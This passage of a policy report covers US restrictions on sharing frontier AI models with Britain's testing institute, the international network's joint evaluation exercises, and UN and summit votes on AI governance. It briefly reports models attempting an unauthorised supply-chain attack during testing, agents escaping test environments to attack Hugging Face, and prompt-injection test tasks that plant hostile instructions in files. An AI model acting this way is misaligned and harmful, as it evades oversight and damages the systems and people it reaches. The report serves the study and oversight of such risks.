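De Zoete also told MPs in his letter that his institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release. The Cabinet Office told ITPro, for its article *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, that those tests took place in the week Mythos 5.1 came out. So OpenAI gave British testers access to its most powerful model in the same week that Anthropic withheld its own. If Washington had a general ban on sharing models with Britain at that point, OpenAI either was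 exempt or did not comply.

Britain could not check the results Anthropic reported for Mythos 5.1. In the company's simulations, the model took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5, according to eWeek. Anthropic cautioned that the test does not predict real-world behaviour. UK AISI had done the same kind of work on Mythos 5 and was well placed to repeat it on Mythos 5.1.

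### The request reported on 24 September

On 24 September, Politico reported that ONCD had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from UK AISI until American authorities had reviewed them. It cited an unnamed person familiar with the matter and an unnamed senior administration official (Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026)). An unnamed British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, whose story appeared in Business Standard. OpenAI declined to comment, and the White House and Anthropic did not respond.

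The senior official gave two reasons, that "they're American companies" and that this "has been our policy with every new frontier model". If the second is literally true, the policy existed before it was reported. The British tests of GPT-6 Astra do not contradict him, because American agencies may have finished with that model before OpenAI passed it on to Britain. But nobody outside the governments and companies knows the order of events.

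ITPro linked the request to Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies had launched on 22 September. If that is right, the models were already out when the story appeared. UK AISI could have examined any that were on general sale by using them as an ordinary customer, but it would not have had versions with the safeguards removed. It would also have missed the weeks before release, when a developer can still change a safeguard that testers have broken.

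The British government avoided a quarrel. Its statement on 25 September repeated word for word a line it had used about Mythos 5.1 two weeks earlier, that "these risks do not stop at national borders". The government neither confirmed nor denied the American request.

### The reversal in October

The Telegraph reported on Sunday 11 October that the Trump administration had withdrawn the request, so developers could again give UK AISI early access without getting into trouble with the White House. Trump's spokespeople, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately comment, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026). The next day the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in a London speech that Britain had worked with the US government "to retain access" to the most powerful models before their release.

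"Retain" is a careful word because it implies no loss of access. The Indian Express notes in its report of the speech that ministers have never confirmed that the institute lost access more widely. On the official British account, Anthropic withheld one model and Britain kept its access to the rest. Only the press and unnamed officials have described a wider loss and a recovery.

Narayan said that UK AISI was now evaluating the latest generation of models, but the only one he named was Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The reported request went to OpenAI and Anthropic, so his example shows that the institute had early access to a Google model, but not that either of those companies had resumed sharing.

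The episode is often said to have lasted 17 days, for example in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). That is the time between Politico's story and the Telegraph's. The request must have come before Politico's story, and the withdrawal may have come before the Telegraph's.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Commerce requires a licence for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Lutnick's letter; Anthropic's statement |
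| 26 June | Commerce exempts trusted partners, for Mythos 5 only | Lutnick's second letter; Anthropic's statement |
| 26 June | OpenAI limits GPT-5.6 at the government's request | OpenAI's statement |
| 30 June | Commerce lifts both controls | Lutnick's third letter; Anthropic's statement |
| 17 July | Government approval of partner lists under Gold Eagle | Two unnamed people; an official disputes it |
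| 1 September | Anthropic keeps Mythos 5.1 from all organisations outside the US | De Zoete's letter, on what Anthropic told his institute |
| By 24 September | ONCD asks two companies to hold models back from UK AISI | Two unnamed sources, one a US official; an unnamed British official |
| By 11 October | Washington withdraws the request | The Telegraph; Narayan confirms access, but no earlier loss |

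There is less evidence for events later in the year. In June the government acted by letter, under a named statute, and a customer could take the government to court. By September it was apparently making requests instead. A company can refuse a request, at least formally, but outsiders have nothing to challenge, and the public learns of the request only if somebody talks to a reporter.

### Why hold models back from an ally?

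The White House wanted to make sure that American systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners, according to Politico's sources. This is sensible, because a model that finds unknown flaws in software is most dangerous before anyone has repaired them, and each extra organisation that holds the model adds to the risk of a leak. American officials were reportedly worried in June that a group linked to China had got into Mythos 5. This reason also fits the government's treatment of OpenAI's American customers, who had to wait for GPT-5.6 too.

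This is a less convincing reason to exclude UK AISI in particular. The institute had worked with Mythos since the spring, and its tests help find the weaknesses that the White House wanted repaired. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called the Mythos 5.1 decision a "worrying precedent" and noted that UK AISI has more capacity overall than its American counterpart. Chatham House argued in July that shutting out foreign institutes does not improve American readiness and weakens the evidence that governments would need in a shared crisis. However, a review lasting a few weeks does Britain little harm if it still receives the model before release, and the reported request was for a delay of that kind.

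British officials quoted by the Financial Times feared a broader "protectionist shift" among American AI companies that were falling into line with the administration. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a British think tank, expected more of it. He argued that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset, and can see a British-led network of institutes that depends on early access as an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. The official's remark about American companies supports him. But protectionism usually means shielding domestic firms from foreign competitors, and UK AISI sells nothing. The administration also wanted foreigners to buy American AI, and it let Anthropic sell Fable 5 worldwide from 1 July. McBride's explanation is better than the newspaper's word "protectionist", because Washington was guarding early knowledge of the models, and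 perhaps the authority that comes with it.

Anthropic may have had its own good reasons to wait before handing over a newer model. During UK AISI's tests that summer, Mythos 5 attempted an unauthorised supply-chain attack, trying to slip harmful code into software that other people use. A human rejected the code, and investigators found no real-world harm. Anthropic paused some external cyber evaluations and tightened its containment, and the institute began building new network controls and live monitoring, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

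This explanation does not fit Anthropic's choice of whom to exclude. If it had been worried about laboratories with weak containment, it would have excluded those laboratories in any country. Instead, it excluded everyone outside the United States and gave the model to comparable American bodies. It seems to have been more concerned about Washington's reaction than about the testing. After June, Anthropic had promised to collaborate on future releases, was in a legal fight with the Pentagon, which had labelled it a supply-chain risk, and knew how quickly Commerce could shut its products down. It may have kept Mythos 5.1 in the United States because officials asked, or because it expected them to object. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* presents the refusal as a result of the ONCD request but gives no source for the link, and Anthropic has not explained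 its decision publicly.

Bargaining is the explanation with the least evidence. It is worth considering because Washington had already held up the Tech Prosperity Deal over unrelated trade disputes. News of the request came two days after Prime Minister Andy Burnham met Trump in New York, during a week in which Burnham was promoting UK AISI as a leading body in global AI safety. The American lawyer Preston Byrne suggested that Britain might see American software earlier if it stopped policing online speech. But no report describes a demand attached to the models or a British concession to get them back, though both governments would have every reason to keep such a deal quiet. Narayan attributed the restored access to conversations between ministers and technology executives at a summit with King Charles III, and the Telegraph attributed it to Narayan's lobbying.

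On balance, security concerns best explain the September request, while fear of displeasing Washington best explains what happened with Mythos 5.1. The administration's suspicion of international rules may also have made it easier to treat Britain like any other foreign partner waiting for access.

### What the restored access rests on

Britain's access depends on the developers' consent and on the US government not objecting. The October change removed the US objection. According to the Telegraph, developers can share models with Britain again, but this does not oblige them to. The reports of Narayan's speech mention conversations but no written terms. They do not indicate how long American agencies may spend on a review, or whether Britain would hear of a new restriction before the companies did.

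When Bloomberg asked the minister how durable the arrangement was, he replied that a country that relies on somebody else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", in the version published by NDTV Profit, but said he was "very confident" that the institute would be able to test the latest models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that the institute can no longer take privileged access for granted and should develop work that depends less on such access, such as setting requirements for private firms that test AI. McBride called any British strategy that relied on the institute beyond the next two years "unserious".

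A single refusal is enough to establish this kind of dependence, because it shows that others can withhold access. In June an American minister cut off every foreign user of two models in an afternoon, and the British government could only stay in touch. In September a private company kept a model from the world's best-funded testing institute without giving a public reason. Other countries are probably at least as exposed, because few could offer as much in return for access as Britain, which has the oldest institute, close intelligence ties with Washington and a record of finding flaws that developers want to know about.

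The same case is poor evidence about American policy towards foreign testers in general. It involves two companies and one foreign institute over about four months, during which the administration changed course more than once. Countries that never had early access don't appear in the record because they had none to lose, and newspapers report refusals far more readily than tests that go ahead as planned. The effect of Trump's doctrine also can't be separated in this case from that of the models' new hacking abilities.

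### Testing since October

The UK's AI Security Institute published work on both companies' models that autumn. On 23 October it published a study of why Mythos 5 had attempted the unauthorised attack in the institute's tests. Mythos 5 was the older model, which the institute had first seen before June.

The stronger sign came on 1 December, when the institute published tests of GPT-6 Astra and a newer OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra. In every run they completed, both models broke into "Zero Energy", a simulated company network that the institute had designed to be hard to attack. The older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026). No human defenders were watching the network, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better start than the testers intended.

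OpenAI's safeguards were switched off for these tests, which is hard to arrange without the developer's help, so OpenAI was very likely cooperating closely with the British testers again, if it had ever stopped. The published accounts don't establish whether the institute had GPT-6.2 Astra before its release, the kind of access in dispute. The institute plans to run the same test on other companies' models, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

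In September, The Next Web proposed treating Mythos 5.1 as an exception if Anthropic's next frontier model reached UK AISI before launch. Claude Opus 5.5 came out within two weeks, but ITPro reported that it was among the models the White House wanted held back. The test therefore cannot be applied until Anthropic releases a model after the October reversal.

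## What the network of testing institutes has produced

Countries without early access to American models could still do technical work with the American and British institutes through the Network. Since November 2024, its ten members have published a list of practices they agree on, one guidance document and reports on three joint testing exercises. The reports list American testers in only the first exercise, but the guidance document relies heavily on an American draft.

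### How the members work

One to three institutes lead each exercise. They choose the models and tasks and run most of the tests, usually with UK AISI's Inspect or with Moonshot, an open-source toolkit from Singapore. Other members translate the tasks, judge the answers by hand, or repeat some of the tests with different settings. Directors and specialists meet alongside events that AI researchers already attend, such as the machine-learning conferences in Vancouver, San Diego and Seoul.

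In all three exercises the members mainly wanted to improve their methods, and they treated the models' scores as secondary. This is useful because a government can't do much with another country's test results until it knows whether its own institute would have got the same numbers.

### A six-point gap in school arithmetic

In the pilot exercise of autumn 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran public tests on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Their experts met every week and wrote down the settings they chose. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, the members knew that two of the three tests were probably too easy to separate good models from better ones. They used the tests anyway to see whether three teams could get the same result.

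At first, the three institutes could not get matching results when they tested the same model. On GSM8K, a test made up of arithmetic word problems for schoolchildren, all three showed the model eight solved examples and told it to reason step by step. The American and Singaporean institutes even used the same eight examples, but the American institute measured 96.4% correct answers and Singapore's measured 89.9%.

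The teams exchanged code and logs, read the model's answers together and found two causes: the limit on how much text the model could produce, and the rule the software used to pick the final answer out of that text. A model can reason correctly and still be marked wrong if the limit cuts it off before it gives its answer, or if the software looks for the answer in the wrong place. Once the teams had aligned these settings, Singapore's score for the same model rose by about 6.3 percentage points to 96.2%.

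The differences on the reading test, SQuAD 2.0, could not be fixed in the same way. The test includes questions that the passage doesn't answer, to see whether the model makes up an answer. The institutes deliberately wrote different prompts. The model scored 73.3 with Britain's basic instructions and 77.5 with Singapore's, which included four examples. The Americans spent longer on detailed instructions and had the model reason step by step, and it scored 82.7. No institute had made a mistake, and the British score may be closer to what a casual user would get and the American score to what a determined user would.

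A nine-point gap from prompting alone is large for this field. Claude 3.5 Sonnet led in software engineering that autumn by only two points. If two countries each test a different model with their own prompts, they could easily rank the models in the wrong order.

The US institute also tested Llama's general knowledge in fourteen languages. The model did best in English and far worse in Yoruba and Swahili, but the institute had given it examples of reasoning only in English. Other members of the network pointed out that native speakers could make such tests fairer.

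### Ten languages and one lock of hair

Singapore, Japan and Britain led the next exercise, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), which members presented in Paris on 11 and 12 February 2025. The full report, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), lists participants from every member except the United States.

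The institutes tested two downloadable models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, in English and nine other languages, from French and Mandarin to Telugu and Kiswahili. They began with about 700 English prompts. Some asked for help with violent crime, other crimes, breaches of privacy or theft of intellectual property, and others tried to trick the model into ignoring its instructions. Members translated these into more than 6,000 new prompts. A third AI model judged whether each answer was acceptable, and people who knew the language checked its verdicts and overruled it where they disagreed.

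On average, 85.1% of one model's answers were acceptable, compared with 73.7% of the other's. Vij and colleagues do not say which model is which. Safeguards were usually a little weaker in other languages than in English, and weakest against attempts to trick the model. Privacy was an exception, where English scored 8 points below the best other language for one model and 14 points below for the other.

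The AI judge disagreed with the human checkers on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15% in Telugu and 6.7% in Korean. The most common disagreement was over answers that opened with a warning and then helped anyway. One user claimed to have a lock of hair from a named man and asked if it could be used for a DNA test. The model mentioned legal and ethical considerations but explained what the test would need. The AI judge accepted the answer because of the warning, and the human checker rejected it. An institute with no Japanese speakers could not have noticed such errors.

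Agreeing on test settings does not remove every difference between countries. Canada's team translated prompts into Hong Kong Cantonese but judged the answers from the perspective of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. Some prompts meant to test malicious use no longer did so, because the legal and cultural context had changed. Two institutes can therefore understand the same answer correctly and still disagree about whether it is safe.

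The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier AI developers, links to the report in *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026). This is a small sign that companies have noticed the work, but it does not show that any developer has changed its tests.

### AI agents and the limits of a pass rate

The same nine members then tested AI agents and published their findings in July 2025. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* calls this the Network's largest exercise to date. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of private information, and Britain the work on hacking.

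In the tests for fraud and leaks, the agents received simulated tools and 156 tasks in each of nine languages. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes three kinds of task. Some were plainly harmful, such as finding a fake passport. Others were harmless, but the agent had to read a file containing a hostile instruction, such as to send the user's money to a stranger. The rest were harmless but easy to mishandle, such as posting a batch of tweets when one contained a password.

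One agent passed an average of 46% of the tasks across languages and the other passed 23%, far below the scores for conversation in the previous exercise. These figures make the agents look more dangerous than they were, because an agent also failed if it refused a harmless task or lacked the skill to finish it. In English, about 30% of the harmless tasks failed because of execution errors. France's institute concluded that a single pass rate for all three kinds of task is extremely hard to interpret.

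Pass rates alone can also mislead governments, because a less capable model can look safer. Canada's team found that on innocent tasks, including those with a hostile instruction hidden in a file, both agents had higher pass rates in Farsi than in English. The team suspected that the agents weren't capable enough in Farsi to carry out the hostile instructions, since many tools failed in that language. It expected the models to become less safe in Farsi as their command of it improved.

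The hacking tests used two downloadable models. Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran them (European Commission, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise*, 2025), and Canada, Kenya and South Korea helped analyse the results. The testers gave each model ten attempts at every puzzle in two public collections and changed one setting at a time. Most settings made little difference. For example, doubling the amount of text an agent could use, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens, produced almost no extra successes.

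How an institute counts attempts matters much more. In the easier collection of 79 puzzles, one model solved 39 in some attempts but not in others. For the other model, the number was 45. An institute that reports the average across attempts would therefore publish a very different score from one that reports the best of ten, even with identical data. Faulty test environments also added noise. A keyword search found signs of such faults in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. One puzzle's instructions gave the wrong name for a file the agents were supposed to open, which caused four of ten attempts to fail.

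The published report is about careful comparison, but it mixes up two models. In the statistical analysis by Seah and colleagues, the success rate of "Model E" falls when the testers make its output more random, while that of "Model F" hardly changes. Their recommendations attribute the decline to Model F, and UK AISI's summary repeats the error. The advice to choose settings separately for each model still holds.

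No American appears among the participants, though the testers used CAISI's version of the harder puzzles. The United States was still in the Network, and its representatives attended that month's meeting in Vancouver, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources. Australia and Canada led a research agenda there on the risks of AI-generated content.

### The new name and the missing aims

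CAISI hosted the network's members in San Diego in early December 2025. They renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. The new name dropped the word "Safety", as MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025) pointed out, but the Canadian and Singaporean institutes still had it in their own names in summer 2026.

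The network's stated purpose changed more than its name. In the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission statement* (2024), members aimed to help governments and society understand the risks of advanced AI and to suggest ways to "minimize harm". They planned to share results from their domestic evaluations, develop common approaches to interpreting tests, and help countries at all levels of development take part. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, which announced the change, describes a Network that builds "internationally recognised approaches for measuring and evaluating the capabilities of advanced AI". It links this work to public trust, adoption of AI and new jobs. It does not use the words "risk" or "harm", or include the plans to share domestic results, interpret tests together or bring in more countries.

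Press releases leave out a lot, so these omissions alone are weak evidence, but later publications confirm some of them. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* (February 2026) lists eight practices that members agreed on. Most are basic scientific practice, such as stating the purpose of a test in advance, giving margins of error and letting others repeat the work. One is to consider different languages and cultures, so the multilingual work had a lasting influence.

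The members left five questions open, including whether an evaluation needs a "risk model", an account of how the thing it measures could cause harm in the real world. Some attendees noted, correctly, that evaluations don't always measure risk. But the group was founded to understand the dangers of AI, and it would probably have found this question easier to answer in 2024.

### The guidance document of July 2026

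Members planned to meet at the India AI Impact Summit in February, and met in Seoul in July alongside another machine-learning conference. The Network, now abbreviated NAAIMES, published its first guidance document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), at the same time. It is for independent evaluators, mainly those using existing tests that software can mark.

Much of the advice addresses problems from the joint exercises. Evaluators should mark all answers by the same rules, but may adapt prompts to each model if they want to find out the most it can do. This is a sensible way to handle the disagreement over the reading test. Evaluators should also check an AI judge against human judgements, which the multilingual exercise had shown to be necessary. They should tune their prompts on one set of questions and take the final score from another, because a prompt tuned and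 scored on the same questions might suit only those questions.

The document leaves out much of testing institutes' work on dangerous models, including attempts to break safeguards, tests of agents, and studies of how much a model helps an attacker or how likely it is to behave in a certain way. It also does not cover how to interpret the results. Later guidance may address some of these topics. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says later guidance will pay particular attention to agents, but mentions no joint exercise after the one in July 2025.

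NIST had already published AI 800-2, a draft on automated tests, and the Network's document refers to it about ten times. The document also cites a joint paper by UK AISI and CAISI on analysing test logs, which is evidence that the two institutes were still doing research together after their work with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025. But the United States is missing from a series of essays on the open questions. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), lists contributions only from Canada, the EU, France and Singapore.

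| Stage | What the United States contributed |
|---|---|
| November 2024, launch and pilot | Hosted the meeting and took the chair; one of three testers |
| February 2025, multilingual exercise | Not among the listed participants |
| July 2025, agents and Vancouver meeting | Attended the meeting; CAISI's code used in the hacking tests; no listed testers |
| December 2025, San Diego | Hosted the meeting; Britain became coordinator |
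| February 2026, agreed practices | Draft guidance and experience from CAISI's work |
| July 2026, guidance document | NIST's draft as the main foundation; no essay in the members' series |

### Did the new purpose save the Network or empty it?

The table shows the Americans moving from running tests with others to writing the rules for tests, rather than steadily withdrawing. Their absence from the multilingual exercise is poor evidence of Trump's influence. Members presented that exercise 22 days after his inauguration. They could hardly have translated and checked so much material in that time, so they very probably divided up the work under Biden. The Americans' absence from the agent exercise is easier to connect with the new administration, whose June 2025 task list for CAISI named no foreign partner, though CAISI's small staff is another possible reason.

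A narrower technical purpose may have made it easier for the United States to stay. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) ties CAISI's participation to Lutnick's instructions and the Action Plan. NIST wants the work to "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". It also credits CAISI with founding the Network, although the Network was founded under Biden, so officials seem to consider it worth claiming as their own. But Americans had gone to Vancouver while the Network still had "Safety" in its name, and there is no public evidence that they would have left if the word had stayed.

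It is partly true that the Network survived by giving up its original purpose. The joint exercises on languages and agents dealt with fraud, hacking and ways around safeguards, while the 2026 guidance is mostly about measuring capabilities in general. Members published three exercises between November 2024 and July 2025 but, according to UK AISI, had none to announce a year later. A written guide takes less work than a joint exercise, but institutes learn less about one another from it.

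Even so, "emptied" is too strong. The pilot's leaders had deliberately avoided producing new safety results, and none of the three exercises involved sharing an institute's own findings about an unreleased model. In changing the name, the members therefore dropped some promises they had barely begun to keep. The work on methods continued, and the earlier exercises improved the later guidance.

In *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, Finlay (2026), who heads the non-profit Partnership on AI, calls the Network one of the most tangible innovations of the AI summits. She wants to link it to the UN's scientific panel on AI. That link would give more countries a say in what the institutes measure. It might also lead the Network's American member to leave, since NIST has promised to use the discussions to "advocate for U.S. interests".

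### Shared methods without shared models

Common methods let an institute use results that it could not have produced itself. If Japan's institute knows how UK AISI prompts a model and marks its answers, it can tell whether a worrying British score would also worry its own experts. Common methods also let institutes divide the work. Kenya wrote fraud tasks and Canada judged answers in Farsi, which a British team would have found hard to do alone. Any member can apply the methods to models that are free to download, or to products already on sale.

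But having a testing method does not give an institute access to a model before its release. In September 2026, Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from every organisation outside the United States, so nine of the Network's ten members could not apply their new guidance to it. Britain was one of the nine, despite its role as the Network's coordinator.

Governments also have to decide what a test result means. Two institutes could give a model the same hacking score, and one government might warn its hospitals while the other does nothing. The Network never had authority over such decisions. Its 2024 plan to develop common ways of interpreting tests would have brought members closer to deciding together, but the 2026 guidance leaves interpretation to each evaluator.

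## What summit declarations and United Nations votes record

Governments state shared positions on the dangers of AI mostly at summits and in the United Nations (UN), where signatures and votes are public. These records are good evidence of which governments the United States sided with, but much weaker evidence of how much governments cooperated.

| Date | Text | Support | United States | Britain | Severe risks in the text |
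|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the EU | Signed | Signed | Yes, up to "catastrophic" harm |
| May 2024 | Seoul Statement of Intent | 10 countries and the EU | Signed | Signed | Indirectly, through plans to monitor safety incidents |
| February 2025 | Paris summit declaration | 61 countries at first | Did not sign | Did not sign | Not among its main points |
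| August 2025 | UN resolution creating a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue | Consensus | Did not block it | Did not block it | Only "risks" in general |
| February 2026 | UN vote appointing the panel | 117 to 2, with 2 abstentions | Against | Neither against nor abstaining | No; it approved 40 names |
| September 2026 | Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | 20 countries and the European Commission at launch | Did not sign | Did not sign | Yes, including AI that gets round tests and breaks into systems |
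| November 2026 | Paris Call for AI Safety and Security | 6 countries and 10 companies | Attended, did not sign | Attended, did not sign | Yes, including weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control |
| November 2026 | Russian draft resolution in a UN committee | 79 to 57, with 42 abstentions | Probably against | Probably against | Not among its reported points |

### Paris without London or Washington

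Sixty-one countries, including China, France and India, initially signed the declaration of the Paris AI Action Summit on 11 February 2025. They wanted AI to be "open", "inclusive" and "ethical", according to TRT Global's *61 pays s'engagent pour une IA "ouverte", "inclusive" et "éthique"*, and called for closer coordination of AI governance and less market concentration. Sustainability was another priority, and the summit created an observatory under the International Energy Agency to track AI's energy use. Catastrophic harm from the most capable models, the main worry at Bletchley, was not among these points.

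A spokesman for Keir Starmer, then the British prime minister, said that Britain joined only initiatives that were in its national interest and had not been able to agree to every part of the text. He said Britain had worked with the French throughout and would keep working with them on other initiatives. A government could say the same about any text it disliked, so this explains very little. The American reason has to be inferred from Vance's speech at the summit, where he warned that excessive regulation could kill a growing industry.

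Britain may have had its own reasons for not signing, although it renamed its testing institute three days later, which made it look as if it was following the United States. Starmer's spokesman said he did not know why the Americans had not signed, and in January the British government had already announced its own policy of testing AI before regulating it. The two governments may even have had opposite complaints, with Britain wanting more about security in the text and the United States wanting less about governance.

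At the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026, Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, rejected global governance of AI. Summit declarations are not binding, so a government can reject global governance and still endorse a declaration. His speech is evidence of American policy towards international bodies, but a poor guide to which declarations the United States would sign.

### How the United States came to vote against a panel of scientists

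In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 experts assess the technology's risks, opportunities and effects, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments discuss policy. The EU's representative welcomed the consensus on the resolution creating them, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

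The United States could have demanded a vote on the AI panel in August 2025 but did not. At the same meeting, it was willing to cast the only vote against a text on cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics. That text passed by 114 to 1, with 19 abstentions. Washington therefore probably found the AI panel tolerable, or too unimportant to fight over.

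A month later Kratsios took a harder line at a Security Council debate on AI chaired by South Korea, according to the unofficial transcript in the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025). The Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* quotes him as saying, "We totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control". The next day the General Assembly held the first session of the Global Dialogue, on the social, economic and scientific effects of AI. An expert quoted by Newsday expected the UN's new mechanisms to be "mostly powerless", which would mean they lacked the kind of control Kratsios was rejecting.

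On 12 February 2026 the Assembly met to appoint the panel's members, and this time the United States asked for a recorded vote. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026) gives the result as 117 in favour and 2 against, the United States and Paraguay, with Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The UN has 193 members, so 72 did not vote. AP (2026) reported that American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, along with Russia and China. Britain was not among the four countries that opposed or abstained, so it either voted in favour or did not vote.

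The American delegation called the panel "a significant overreach" of the UN's role. It also complained that the selection had not been transparent and that authoritarian governments might influence such international bodies. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, replied that three UN bodies had independently reviewed more than 2,600 candidates. The final list included two Americans and two Chinese.

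This vote is probably the most informative entry in the table. The American delegation chose to put its objection on record, and Uruguay, speaking for a large group of developing countries, regretted that a vote was needed. The panel writes an annual report that draws together existing research and has no power to regulate. Elsewhere the administration has mostly objected to international rules, but here it opposed a shared scientific assessment, which is much closer to what the testing institutes do. It objected to the panel "as currently constituted", which left open the possibility of supporting a different version.

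The panel began its work even though the US government had voted against it. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports that the panel published an account of an accident at OpenAI, an American company, as the General Assembly opened in September 2026. The account explained to other governments how OpenAI's agents had broken out of their test environments and attacked Hugging Face.

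### Twenty countries call for control

Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models on 21 September 2026. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists 22 names from 20 countries and the European Commission, whose signatory was Ursula von der Leyen. Finland's president and prime minister both signed. A day later, Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries, possibly because another had joined or Finland was counted twice.

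The signatories pointed to AI systems that had recently got round testing safeguards and broken into real computer systems. They made three requests:

- that companies adopt open safety protocols, with "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and independent evaluators who get enough access to assess the risks;
- that governments coordinate common standards and share reports of serious incidents;
- that UN members "explore creating" an international institution that could set standards, enable verification, and call states together when models cross certain thresholds of capability.

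Asking companies for mandatory testing is odd, because only governments can make a test compulsory. The third request is more ambitious than anything in the Bletchley Declaration, whose signatories resolved mainly to build a shared understanding of the risks. But the Call is not binding, creates no agency and does not define the thresholds (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026).

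The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were absent from the launch, according to The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026). The network of testing institutes also split evenly over the Call. Australia, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and the European Commission signed, while Britain, France, Japan, South Korea and the United States did not. These ten members had been sharing test methods for almost two years, so agreeing on methods evidently did not commit them to any view on international oversight.

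Most of the absent governments probably had different reasons from Washington's. ChannelNews' *Plus de 20 pays signent une déclaration appelant à une régulation mondiale* (2026) suggests that a government may decline to sign because it would rather initiate its own text than join another's. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, said he preferred to develop safety standards through the G20, which Britain chairs in 2027. France produced its own text seven weeks later.

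On 22 September, Trump told the General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects" attempts to build a "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to The Journal's *‘We will slow down as much as necessary’*. Guterres had asked the same audience for a multilateral framework with "credible and independent oversight".

### The developers address the Security Council

France held the rotating presidency of the Security Council that month and called a ministerial briefing on frontier AI for 23 September. The Council had first met on AI in 2023, and Antony Blinken, then the US secretary of state, chaired a similar meeting in 2024, according to The Korea Times' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). New York University's Center on International Cooperation calls the 2026 briefing the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly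 capable AI, including the loss of human control. France argued that AI is a matter of international security because it makes dangerous expertise in hacking, biology and chemistry easier to obtain.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic told the Council that AI, if managed poorly, "could be a risk to humanity as a whole". According to ChannelNews, he proposed that governments begin with narrow agreements that every member could support, such as a ban on using AI to design biological weapons. They would then build systems for evaluating models and verifying one another's compliance, and agree on common tests for loss of control and a way to notify one another of serious incidents. Sam Altman of OpenAI said that laboratories in San Francisco could not make the most important decisions alone, and that those decisions would require international cooperation.

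Speaking for the United States, Kratsios replied that "you cannot govern technology you do not understand", according to The Indian Express's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. He wanted the Council and similar bodies to share best practices that help countries build their own expertise. He also said that rapid progress did not justify pausing development or constraining it with new global structures. International dialogue, he said, must not "drift towards global governance", as quoted in dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*.

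His first point is sound, but it supports having bodies that study AI, and seven months earlier the United States had voted against appointing one. His point about best practices deserves more attention than it got, because it fits the Network's work rather well and American officials could have quoted it to defend joint testing.

The administration's language about the UN hardly changed between September 2025 and September 2026. Over the same period, new AI capabilities led the administration to shift its domestic policy from removing rules to asking for early access to frontier models, but they had no visible effect on its view of international bodies.

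China's ambassador, Fu Cong, urged more cross-border cooperation and attacked "certain major Powers" for seeking "digital hegemony". The British foreign secretary also disagreed with Kratsios, though more politely. *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence* (Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, 2026) called for governments to see what AI companies were doing and to work towards "a single set of global principles and standards", and described the British institute as working "hand in glove with the United States". The next day, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute.

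The Council meeting produced speeches but no votes. Perhaps its clearest result is that the head of one American company asked for common international tests and the head of another asked for international cooperation, while an American official opposed global governance.

### The Paris Call and the G7

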